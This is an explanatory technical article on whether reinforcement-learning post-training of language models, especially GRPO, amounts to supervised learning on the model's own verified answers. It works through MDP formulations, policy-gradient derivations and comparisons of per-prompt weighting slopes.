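# Whether reinforcement-learning post-training of language models is equivalent to supervised learning on outcomes

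## The claim and the decision problem behind it

Reinforcement-learning post-training is a late stage in training a large language model, after the model has learned to continue a text plausibly. The model generates many answers, a program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make right answers more probable and, in most versions, wrong answers less probable. Developers use this stage mainly for mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check.

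Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this procedure is in effect supervised learning on the model's own checked answers because of how its designers set up the decision problem. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, took up the argument and connected it with a limit on what such training can achieve. Both arguments depend on what the usual setup counts as a "state".

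### Imitation and checked answers

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, a computer draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until an end token comes up or the text reaches a length limit. The drawing is random, so the same prompt can yield many different responses. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$ the response, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

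$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$ and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters. Researchers call the rule $\pi_\theta$ the policy.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes prompts paired with target responses and adjusts $\theta$ to raise $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each target. People often write the targets, but the model can also generate them. Samineni and colleagues trace one line of work that uses model-generated targets to STaR, a 2022 method that has a model write out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, fine-tunes the model on those, and repeats. They call the general practice filtered iterative SFT.

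Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each response, not a target response. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI described using a verifier to produce the scores. For mathematics, the verifier compares the final answer with a reference and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming contests, it runs the code against test cases. The company left mathematical proofs out of the training set because their correctness was too hard to determine automatically. It applied the method directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning first, and average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

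DeepSeek-AI also reported that its model did better than counterparts trained by conventional supervised learning on human demonstrations. That result does not contradict Samineni and colleagues, who compare reinforcement learning with supervised training on answers that the model itself produced and a verifier accepted. Those targets are very different from human demonstrations.

### The Markov decision process

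Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of choices made in sequence. An MDP has sets of states and actions, a transition rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s, a)$, and a distribution over starting states. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ assigns a probability to each action in each state. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

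A sudoku puzzle is a simple example. The state is the current grid, an action writes a digit into a blank cell, the transition produces the grid with that digit added, and the reward is 1 for a correctly completed grid. The order in which earlier digits were entered doesn't affect later transitions or rewards. This is the Markov property, which means that the state contains everything about the past that affects future transitions and rewards. In Yuan and Xie's formulation, any two histories that lead to the same state must have the same distributions of later transitions and rewards.

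A good choice of state can greatly reduce how much a learner has to learn. Suppose ten cells are blank and the player writes only correct digits. Each blank is either filled or not, so there are 1,024 possible grids. Because the digits can be written in any order, there are 9,864,101 possible histories. Whatever a learner finds out about one grid applies to every history that leads to it.

Transitions in an MDP can be uncertain, as when a robot's wheel slips, so the learner has to find out by trial what its actions do. Rewards can also come long after the actions that earned them, so the learner has to work out which actions deserve the credit. Many algorithms do this by estimating the value of each state, meaning the total reward to expect from that state on.

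### The whole text as the state

In the standard MDP for language models, an action is one token, and the state is the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$. The transition appends the new token with probability 1. The reward comes only at the end and is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. Yuan and Xie call this formulation history-as-state.

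This is a fair description of practice. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses the same states, actions and transitions for training on human preferences. *Hista and Numca* (2026) also uses them for recent methods, with no discount on later rewards and no reward before termination.

Under this definition, each state can be reached in only one way. If two responses differ in their third token, all their later states differ too, even if the remaining tokens are identical, because the third token remains part of each state. The states therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root, a branch for each possible token and the finished responses at the tips. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) calls this property history-injectivity and contrasts it with a robot arm, which can reach the same joint positions through many different movements.

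With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the tree contains $10^{5000}$ possible responses of 1,000 tokens, so training will practically never visit the same late state twice. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may reach the same equation by different routes, leaving mathematically the same task. In this MDP, the two partial solutions are still separate states with no formal connection. The network may handle them alike, since similar texts tend to produce similar internal activity, but it has to learn to do so.

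The transitions hold no surprises either. The only effect of an action is to append a token, and the training code knows this in advance. Between the first token and the last, nothing happens to which a policy could react. One can therefore bundle the tokens and treat the complete response as a single choice: a prompt arrives, the policy produces $y$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the verifier returns a reward and the episode is over. A problem of this shape is a contextual bandit, a name that goes back to the "one-armed bandits" of casinos. The prompt is the context and every possible response is an arm to pull. The quantity to maximise is

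$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y)\,\big]$$

and it has the same value under both descriptions, because the token probabilities multiply to the probability of the response. *CPGD* (2025) presents the token-level and the response-level MDP side by side as the two formulations in wide use. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the main attraction of the bandit version is that the environment has no unknown dynamics to explore.

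Samineni and colleagues call the token-level problem degenerate on these grounds. The word fits the transitions but can mislead about the rest of the problem. Any unfinished response has some probability of success if the policy continues from there, and that probability may drop sharply at a single wrong digit. The bandit description does not include this quantity. Rafailov and colleagues point to a mismatch of this kind in earlier practice, where the reward treated the response as one arm while the algorithm estimated values token by token. Treating the history as the state therefore does not by itself force an algorithm to ignore which token mattered. That requires a further decision to spread the credit for the outcome evenly over the response. Samineni and colleagues list this as a separate assumption, and their argument needs both.

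Using the full history as the state satisfies the Markov property, although the title of Yuan and Xie's paper could suggest otherwise. The next state depends only on the present text and the new token, and the verifier checks only the finished text. Yuan and Xie want a more compact state, like the sudoku grid, which merges all the histories whose differences no longer matter.

### Tools and other people

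The bandit description suits a model that writes one answer without interruption. Many current systems search the web, run code or exchange messages with a user while answering, so part of the text comes from outside the model.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary training on single responses as a one-step MDP, and training with tools and users as a partially observable MDP, in which the model observes only part of the world's state. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes how each turn works in the second case. The policy selects an action based on all observations and actions so far, and the environment then moves to a new state by its own rule. For example, when a model edits a program and runs its tests, the files on the disk are the environment's state,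 while the model's context contains the edits and the test output.

In this setting the policy determines only how the model responds to tool outputs, not the whole transcript, so we cannot treat the transcript as a single bandit arm. The states still form a tree as long as the context keeps every tool output, because each transcript then has its own state. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* explains that this property, history-injectivity, depends on what the state records and not on whether the outputs are random.

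Tool use therefore brings back transitions that the model does not control, but the state is still the history. *Agent-R1* (2025), which presents a software framework for this kind of training, treats a whole round of interaction, rather than a token, as the basic step. It notes that earlier recipes were developed around single responses or short reasoning traces. Samineni and colleagues also make their argument for single responses.

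### The GRPO objective

The algorithm at the centre of the dispute is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it as a cheaper variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, typically about as large as the language model, to estimate the value of each unfinished response. GRPO does without that network and compares several responses to the same prompt. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-AI's results, shows GRPO as the choice of one replication after another, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still builds on the same formula. GRPO gives each token $t$ of each response $y_i$ a score $\ell_{i,t}$, and the objective, which training maximises, is an average of these scores:

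$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\frac{\ell_{i,t}}{G\,|y_i|}\Bigg]$$

The score of a single token is

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

The expectation is over prompts and groups of $G$ responses $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to each prompt. Shao and colleagues drew 64 responses per question, and DeepSeek-AI drew 16 for its later model. The responses come from $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy at the time of sampling. Dividing by $|y_i|$, the number of tokens in a response, turns the inner sum into an average.

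The ratio $\rho_{i,t} = \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t}) \,/\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$ compares the probability of a token under the current policy with its probability at sampling time. It starts at 1 and can drift as the policy is updated. Shao and colleagues made only one update after each round of sampling, so the ratio stayed at 1. *DeepSeek-R1* split each set of 8,192 sampled responses into 16 batches, so the policy had already changed by the time the later batches were used. Its objective also has one ratio for the whole response instead of one per token, which matches the bandit view of a response as a single action.

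The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, changing a token's probability further does not improve the objective once the token has become 20 percent more probable than it was at sampling, in a good response, or 20 percent less probable, in a bad one. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the limit one-sided, so if an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the gradient that corrects it is not clipped.

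The last term penalises the policy for differing from a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* omits this term, as do Samineni and colleagues in their derivation.

That leaves the advantage $A_i$, which says how much better a response did than the others in its group:

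$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $y_i$, $\bar{r}$ the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose two of the eight responses in a group are correct. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. A correct response gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and a wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero.

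Every token in a response receives the same advantage. In a correct response, a false start that the model later abandoned gets +1.73, the same as the decisive step. If a response goes wrong after ten correct lines, those lines get −0.58 along with the error.

The weights depend on how hard the prompt is for the current model. If seven of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. The rarer outcome always gets a weight larger in magnitude per response. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group doesn't push the policy in any direction.

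### What the two papers assert

The update for this group looks much like SFT on two good answers, together with the reverse of SFT on six bad ones. Samineni and colleagues conclude that GRPO's objective "reduces to filtered Iterative SFT", which they class as on-policy supervised fine-tuning, meaning that the samples come from the current model. In an earlier abstract of *RL in Name Only?*, they asserted the equivalence more bluntly, without the words "on-policy", and suggested that a problem formulated this way hardly needs reinforcement learning. Their objection was to the formulation, and they still expected reinforcement learning in a wider sense to be a great tool for post-training.

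Yuan and Xie write that mainstream methods are "effectively equivalent to outcome-conditioned supervised learning". They say this in their review of related work, as a summary of the result of Samineni and colleagues, and do not prove it themselves. Their wording also shifts the meaning a little. Conditioning on an outcome means learning what responses look like given that they succeeded, but a method that also makes wrong answers less likely does more than that. Yuan and Xie's own contribution is a theoretical analysis and experiments in which the model receives the current state of a puzzle instead of its history of moves.

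Before either paper appeared, Shao and colleagues had already written SFT, fine-tuning on filtered samples, PPO and GRPO as cases of one gradient formula. The methods differ in where the responses come from, what supplies the reward, and what coefficient multiplies each token's gradient. Shao and colleagues concluded that all of them are direct or simplified forms of reinforcement learning. But the same formula also allows another author to call reinforcement learning a kind of SFT. The label therefore matters little compared with the differences in data and coefficients, which could make one method better than another.

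Three separate assertions travel under the name of equivalence, and they need different evidence.

**The claim that the updates have the same form** is mathematical, so a derivation can settle it. Samineni and colleagues derive it assuming rewards of 0 or 1, one advantage per response, no penalty term and ratios inside the clipping range. Training runs meet these conditions only roughly. DeepSeek-AI, for example, added a reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer, so its rewards could take more than two values. Even when the conditions hold, GRPO's weights change with the success rate on each prompt, whereas the supervised method that Samineni and colleagues test gives right and wrong answers equal weight.

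**The trained models perform alike.** Only experiments can show whether this is true. A shared form doesn't guarantee it, because the effects of different weights can add up over thousands of updates. Two quite different algorithms may also happen to reach the same score, so similar performance doesn't imply a shared form. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites several results in which supervised baselines trained on filtered samples compete well with policy-gradient methods in some settings.

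One version of the claim is that reinforcement learning can add no capability that supervised learning could not. Yuan and Xie come close to this when they infer that, when the history is treated as the state, reinforcement learning has not meaningfully gone beyond what supervised learning can represent or optimise. Samineni and colleagues write, more cautiously, that current methods may only be refining abilities the pretrained model already has.

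Whether equivalence to supervised learning would limit reinforcement learning depends largely on where the training solutions come from. Fine-tuning on an outside expert's solutions can introduce answers that the model would almost never have written, so being no better than that would hardly be a limit. Fine-tuning on the model's own checked samples can reinforce only what the model produces at some point. The equivalence concerns this second kind of training, so any limit it implies must come from what the model can sample.

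Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses to a problem is correct. If each response succeeds independently with probability $p$, then pass@k is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 percent and a pass@128 of about 72 percent. Training can therefore raise pass@1 a great deal on problems the model could already solve with repeated sampling. In 2024, Shao and colleagues found that on two mathematics benchmarks, GRPO improved the accuracy of the most common answer among $k$ samples but did not improve pass@k. They took this as a sign that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental abilities.

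Whether that holds in general is disputed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) studies a small, controlled sequence-generation task. Training with the standard sparse reward did not get past the base model's limits, but training with a dense and accurate reward did, and it taught behaviours the base model had given almost no probability. If the result carries over to full-size models, the sparse reward accounts for at least part of the ceiling that Yuan and Xie attribute to the choice of state.

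## How the GRPO update becomes a weighted log-likelihood

Most of the algebra that connects GRPO's update with supervised learning is older than language models. It starts with a method for estimating how changing the parameters affects the expected reward, using only samples and their rewards.

### The gradient of expected reward

Training moves the parameters $\theta$ a small step in the direction that raises the objective fastest. This direction is the gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$. For a single prompt $x$, the expected reward is a sum over all possible responses:

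$$J_x(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

Its gradient is $\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. There are far too many responses to add up, and sampling does not help directly, because this sum is not an average over anything the model generates. A rule from calculus turns it into one. The gradient of a logarithm is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so we can replace $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$:

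$$\nabla_\theta J_x = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Statisticians call $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ the score, and this equation is the score-function identity. The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so even a few samples give an unbiased estimate of it. The verifier only has to return a number and doesn't need to be differentiable.

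With a reward of 0 or 1, a wrong response contributes nothing to the gradient, and a correct response contributes $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the same gradient that SFT would use with $y$ as the target.

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, built a family of algorithms on this identity and named it REINFORCE. In his version, each update is proportional to $(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, where the baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on the sampled output. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the score averages to zero:

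$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Suppose a model has only two possible responses, one correct and one wrong, and its only parameter is the log-odds of the correct one. If the correct response has probability $p = 0.2$, its score is $1 - p = 0.8$ and the wrong response's score is $-p = -0.2$. Without a baseline, one sample in five produces an update of 0.8 and the rest produce none, for an average of 0.16. With a baseline of one half, a correct sample produces an update of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and a wrong one produces $-0.5 \times -0.2 = 0.1$. The average is still 0.16, but individual updates vary much less. Wrong samples now also raise the parameter, because making the wrong response less likely makes the correct one more likely.

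Williams noted that his analysis gave no reason to prefer one baseline over another, although people generally believed that comparing the reward with its recent average worked better. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean descends from that practice. The group mean includes the response's own reward, which strictly violates Williams's condition, but the effect is small because $r_i - \bar{r}$ is $(G-1)/G$ times the difference between $r_i$ and the mean of the other rewards. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect because it changes how much each prompt counts.

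### Simplifying GRPO

Samineni and colleagues begin with the full GRPO objective. They drop the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, citing other work which found that it had little effect because clipping already keeps the policy near the one that generated the samples. They then assume that every ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ lies between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. In that range the clip function does nothing, and the score of a token is simply $\rho_{i,t} A_i$. Since all tokens of a response have the same advantage, $A_i$ can move outside the sum over tokens:

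$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\rho_{i,t}\Bigg]$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, a group contains at most two different advantages, a positive $A^+$ for the correct responses and a negative $A^-$ for the wrong ones. The sum therefore splits in two. To differentiate it, Samineni and colleagues use the same rule as before. The sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is fixed, so $\nabla_\theta \rho_{i,t} = \rho_{i,t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$. If we write $g_i$ for the sum of these terms over the tokens of response $i$, the gradient is

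$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{J} = \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\frac{A^+}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\frac{g_i}{|y_i|} \;+\; \frac{A^-}{G}\sum_{i\,\text{wrong}}\frac{g_i}{|y_i|}\Bigg]$$

In the paper's version of this last line, the length-dependent weights are in front of the sums, as though all responses were equally long. They belong inside the sums, as written here, but this error does not affect the argument.

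Directly after sampling, all ratios equal 1 and $g_i$ is the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$. SFT on the same response would also use $g_i$, with a weight of 1. GRPO's update is therefore a weighted log-likelihood update on every sampled response, with positive weights for correct responses and negative weights for wrong ones. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning discards wrong responses, so Samineni and colleagues add a negatively weighted term for them to make it match GRPO.

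Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, write the same update in a way that makes the weights easier to read. They leave out the division by length and assume one update per round of sampling. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of correct responses in the group, $\hat\nabla_+$ the average score of the correct responses and $\hat\nabla_-$ that of the wrong ones, the group's contribution is

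$$\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}\;\big[\hat\nabla_+ - \hat\nabla_-\big]$$

The GRPO update gives equal weight to raising the average log-likelihood of the correct responses and lowering that of the wrong ones. The weight depends on the group's success rate, and is 0.433 for a group with two correct responses out of eight.

### What the updates climb

The derivation gives the form of a single update but not the quantity that many such updates increase, which is hard to guess because of GRPO's normalisation. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) identify this quantity for a wide class of methods with 0/1 rewards. Let $p$ be the probability that the current policy answers a given prompt correctly, that is, the sum of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all correct responses. On average, these methods perform gradient ascent on $h(p)$, where $h$ is an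 increasing function determined by the choice of weights.

The class contains every method in which the weight of a response depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other $G-1$ responses in its group are correct. When $s$ of the others are correct, the method gives weight $b_s$ to a correct response and $a_s$ to a wrong one. REINFORCE without a baseline has $b_s = 1$ and $a_s = 0$ for every $s$.

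The proof looks at one response at a time. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026), which applies the theorem to a newer set of weights, states the two facts on which it rests. With $R = 1$ for a correct response and $R = 0$ for a wrong one,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta p, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(1-R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = -\nabla_\theta p$$

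The left-hand equation is the score-function identity with $R$ as the reward. The right-hand one follows because the two expectations must add up to the average score, which is zero. If $s$ of the other responses are correct, the expected contribution of this response is therefore $b_s \nabla_\theta p - a_s \nabla_\theta p$. Fixing $s$ does not disturb the two expectations, since the model draws its responses independently. What remains is to average over $s$, which follows a binomial distribution:

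$$h'(p) = \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} (b_s - a_s)\binom{G-1}{s} p^s (1-p)^{G-1-s}$$

The expected update for the prompt is $h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$. The two weights affect it only through their difference, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, just as a baseline doesn't change the expected update in REINFORCE.

For REINFORCE every gap is 1, so $h'(p) = 1$ and $h(p) = p$. Davis and Recht consider a form of rejection sampling that draws $G$ responses and averages the gradient over the correct ones, skipping the prompt if there are none. A correct response then has weight $G/(s+1)$, which gives $h'(p) = (1-(1-p)^G)/p$. As $G$ grows, this approaches $1/p$, the derivative of $\log p$. For GRPO, Davis and Recht replace the group's mean and standard deviation with their exact values under the policy and obtain $h'(p) = 1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

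| Method (idealised) | $h(p)$ | Slope at $p = 0.05$ | Slope at $p = 0.25$ | Slope at $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.59 | 2.31 | 4.59 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | 20 | 4 | 1.05 |

The slope works like an extra learning rate for each prompt. Under $\log p$, a prompt that the model solves one time in twenty gets 19 times the slope of a prompt that it fails one time in twenty. GRPO gives these two prompts the same slope, about twice that of a prompt the model solves 25 percent of the time. The update also depends on $\nabla_\theta p$, which itself varies with $p$. In the model with two responses, $\nabla_\theta p$ is $p(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.05$ the average update is only 0.05 for plain REINFORCE, compared with 0.22 for GRPO and 0.95 for $\log p$.

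If training used only a single prompt, all three methods would update the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size. Davis and Recht point out that a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly every time would maximise all of these objectives. They see no reason to prefer any $h$ to the plain success probability, and compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between two standard loss functions for classification. In real training, thousands of prompts share one set of parameters and the run stops long before every answer is right, so the slopes determine which prompts' gradients prevail when they conflict.

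Methods whose updates are all weighted log-likelihoods can perform very differently. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares three such methods on image classification, where the probability of the correct label is known and one can train on $\log p$ exactly, as supervised learning normally does. REINFORCE, with a reward of 1 for a correct label, made no meaningful progress from a low starting accuracy, while the exact supervised method improved steadily. Averaging the gradient over correct samples only, as in rejection sampling, came close to the supervised result once the number of samples was large enough.

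The arcsine result for GRPO describes an ideal case. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves it separately and cautions that real groups are finite, which adds noise and leaves some groups with no update. Neither proof includes the division by response length. The method that Samineni and colleagues compare with GRPO shows that the idealised slopes are unreliable for very small groups.

### What the supervised method is

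For their experiments, Samineni and colleagues built Filtered-ISFT+-, the signed variant of filtered iterative SFT. It samples five responses per prompt from the current policy and has a verifier label them. It then raises the log-likelihood of the correct responses and lowers that of the wrong ones, both with a constant weight of 0.5. According to their appendices, it also keeps GRPO's ratios and clipping, and it drops groups in which all responses are correct or all are wrong.

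A weight of $+0.5$ for a reward of 1 and $-0.5$ for a reward of 0 equals $r - \tfrac{1}{2}$, which is the weight in Williams's update with a baseline of one half. Before the additions, then, signed filtered SFT is REINFORCE. Because the baseline does not depend on the sampled output, the average update is the gradient of the expected reward, as in the example with two responses. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about weights of $+1$ and $-1$, which are twice as large.

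Training only on correct responses, with equal weights, is also REINFORCE, with a baseline of zero. Samineni and colleagues test this version too. In both cases the update has the form of supervised learning, but the data come from the policy being trained and the labels come from a reward.

The additions do make a difference, and for the dropped groups we can calculate it. A correct response has no effect if all the others are correct too, so $b_{G-1}$ becomes 0, and likewise $a_0$ becomes 0 for a wrong response among wrong ones. The gap between the weights is then $\tfrac{1}{2}$ at $s = 0$ and at $s = G-1$, and 1 everywhere else. Putting this into Davis and Recht's formula gives

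$$h'(p) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p^{G-1} + (1-p)^{G-1}\,\big]$$

The two terms removed by dropping groups agree with a result that Nie and colleagues prove for groups in which every response is wrong. If the algorithm kept such groups, then with weights of one half they would add $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^{G-1}\nabla_\theta p$ to the average update, which would push the success probability up. Even with the groups dropped, the slope is at least one half, so on average the method still raises the success probability on each prompt.

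Division by length affects the update from the beginning, while clipping has no effect until the policy has moved away from the one that generated the samples. Dividing by length changes the effective reward to $(r - \tfrac{1}{2})/|y|$. By the score-function identity, the method then follows the gradient of the average of that quantity, which favours short correct answers and long wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues find that both GRPO and their signed method tend towards longer wrong answers.

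The table compares the methods at the group size Samineni and colleagues used, which is five. We omit length division and clipping, and compute GRPO's standard deviation over the five rewards in the group.

| Method (five responses per prompt) | Slope at $p = 0.05$ | Slope at $p = 0.25$ | Slope at $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, all groups kept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signed filtered SFT, uniform groups dropped | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
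| GRPO | 1.95 | 1.79 | 1.95 |
| Rejection sampling | 4.52 | 3.05 | 1.05 |

GRPO's strong preference for very hard and very easy prompts has almost disappeared. At a success rate of 5 percent, 77 percent of groups contain no correct response and contribute nothing, and the larger weights in the remaining groups only just compensate for this. GRPO's slope is 3.3 times that of signed SFT at $p = 0.05$ and 2.1 times at $p = 0.25$. The ratio ranges from 1.8 at $p = 0.5$ to almost 4 as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. A constant ratio would be equivalent to a different learning rate, so only the variation in the ratio changes the relative emphasis on prompts, by little more than a factor of two.

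This difference matters for the experiments because it grows with the number of responses per prompt. With the 16 responses that DeepSeek-AI used, the ratio varies by a factor of about four across the range of success rates. With the 64 that Shao and colleagues used, it varies by a factor of about eight. With only five responses, GRPO and the signed method should be hard to tell apart, so similar scores would be weaker evidence that the two methods perform similarly with large groups.

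The averages also hide how the two methods differ within individual groups. In a group with one correct response and four wrong ones, GRPO's advantages add up to zero, as they always do, but signed SFT's weights add up to $-1.5$, so its update puts more total weight on lowering likelihoods than on raising them. Two methods can train quite differently when individual updates are this uneven, even if their average updates are similar.

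### Compact states and separate weights for each token

The derivation of the weighted log-likelihood never uses the assumption that the state is the text so far. That text, $y_{i,<t}$, appears in the formulas only as the network's input. Samineni and colleagues nevertheless attribute the weighted log-likelihood to this assumption and to equal credit for every token, and Yuan and Xie draw on their account.

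Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the general case. In any MDP, an attempt $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions, and its probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ is a product. The factors are the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action and the transition rule's probability for each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The starting distribution and the transition rule do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and only the policy's own terms survive:

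$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The score-function identity gives $\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big]$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the attempt. The state $s_t$ can be a full transcript, a sudoku grid or the joint angles of a robot arm, and the transitions between states can be random. For a sudoku model that sees only the current grid, the update raises or lowers the log-probability of each digit it placed, given the grid at that moment. One could equally describe this as supervised fine-tuning on the model's own moves, filtered by whether it solved the puzzle.

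Davis and Recht's theorem carries over in the same way. Its proof requires independent attempts, a 0/1 outcome and an average score of zero, and all three conditions hold when the state is compact. The slopes in both tables therefore apply whether the model receives a grid or its own past moves.

Yuan and Xie used GRPO with a single reward at the end of the puzzle to train both their compact-state models and the models that received the history of moves. The update has the same form in both cases, so any difference in the results must come from what the network receives as input and how well it generalises from it.

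The assumption of equal credit does enter the derivation, at the step that moves $A_i$ outside the sum over tokens. Without it, each token keeps a weight of its own:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A(s_t, a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $A(s_t, a_t)$ is the advantage of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, compared with what the policy achieves on average from that state. Shen and colleagues reach this form by removing from each action's weight everything the action could not have influenced, then subtracting a baseline that depends on the state. The result is still a weighted log-likelihood, but with a separate weight for each action. Yuan and Xie also ran a variant of this kind, in which a rule-based program for each puzzle supplied the optimal advantage of every move. Equal credit therefore explains why there is one weight per response, but not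 why the update looks supervised.

Equal credit also predates its use in language models. In 1992, Williams described an episodic version of REINFORCE for networks that run for several time steps and receive one reward at the end. Each step gets the same factor $r - b$, even though the input from the environment may change at every step. He proved that the average update still follows the gradient of expected reward, and noted that the method in effect spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps.

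The weighted log-likelihood comes from improving a policy by following the gradient of its expected reward. Other kinds of reinforcement learning do not have this form. In a small demonstration with a simulated combination lock, Yuan and Xie trained two networks with deep Q-learning, one given the lock's current position and the other given the history of actions. Deep Q-learning fits estimates of future reward and then prefers the action with the highest estimate. Its update is not a weighted log-likelihood for either network.

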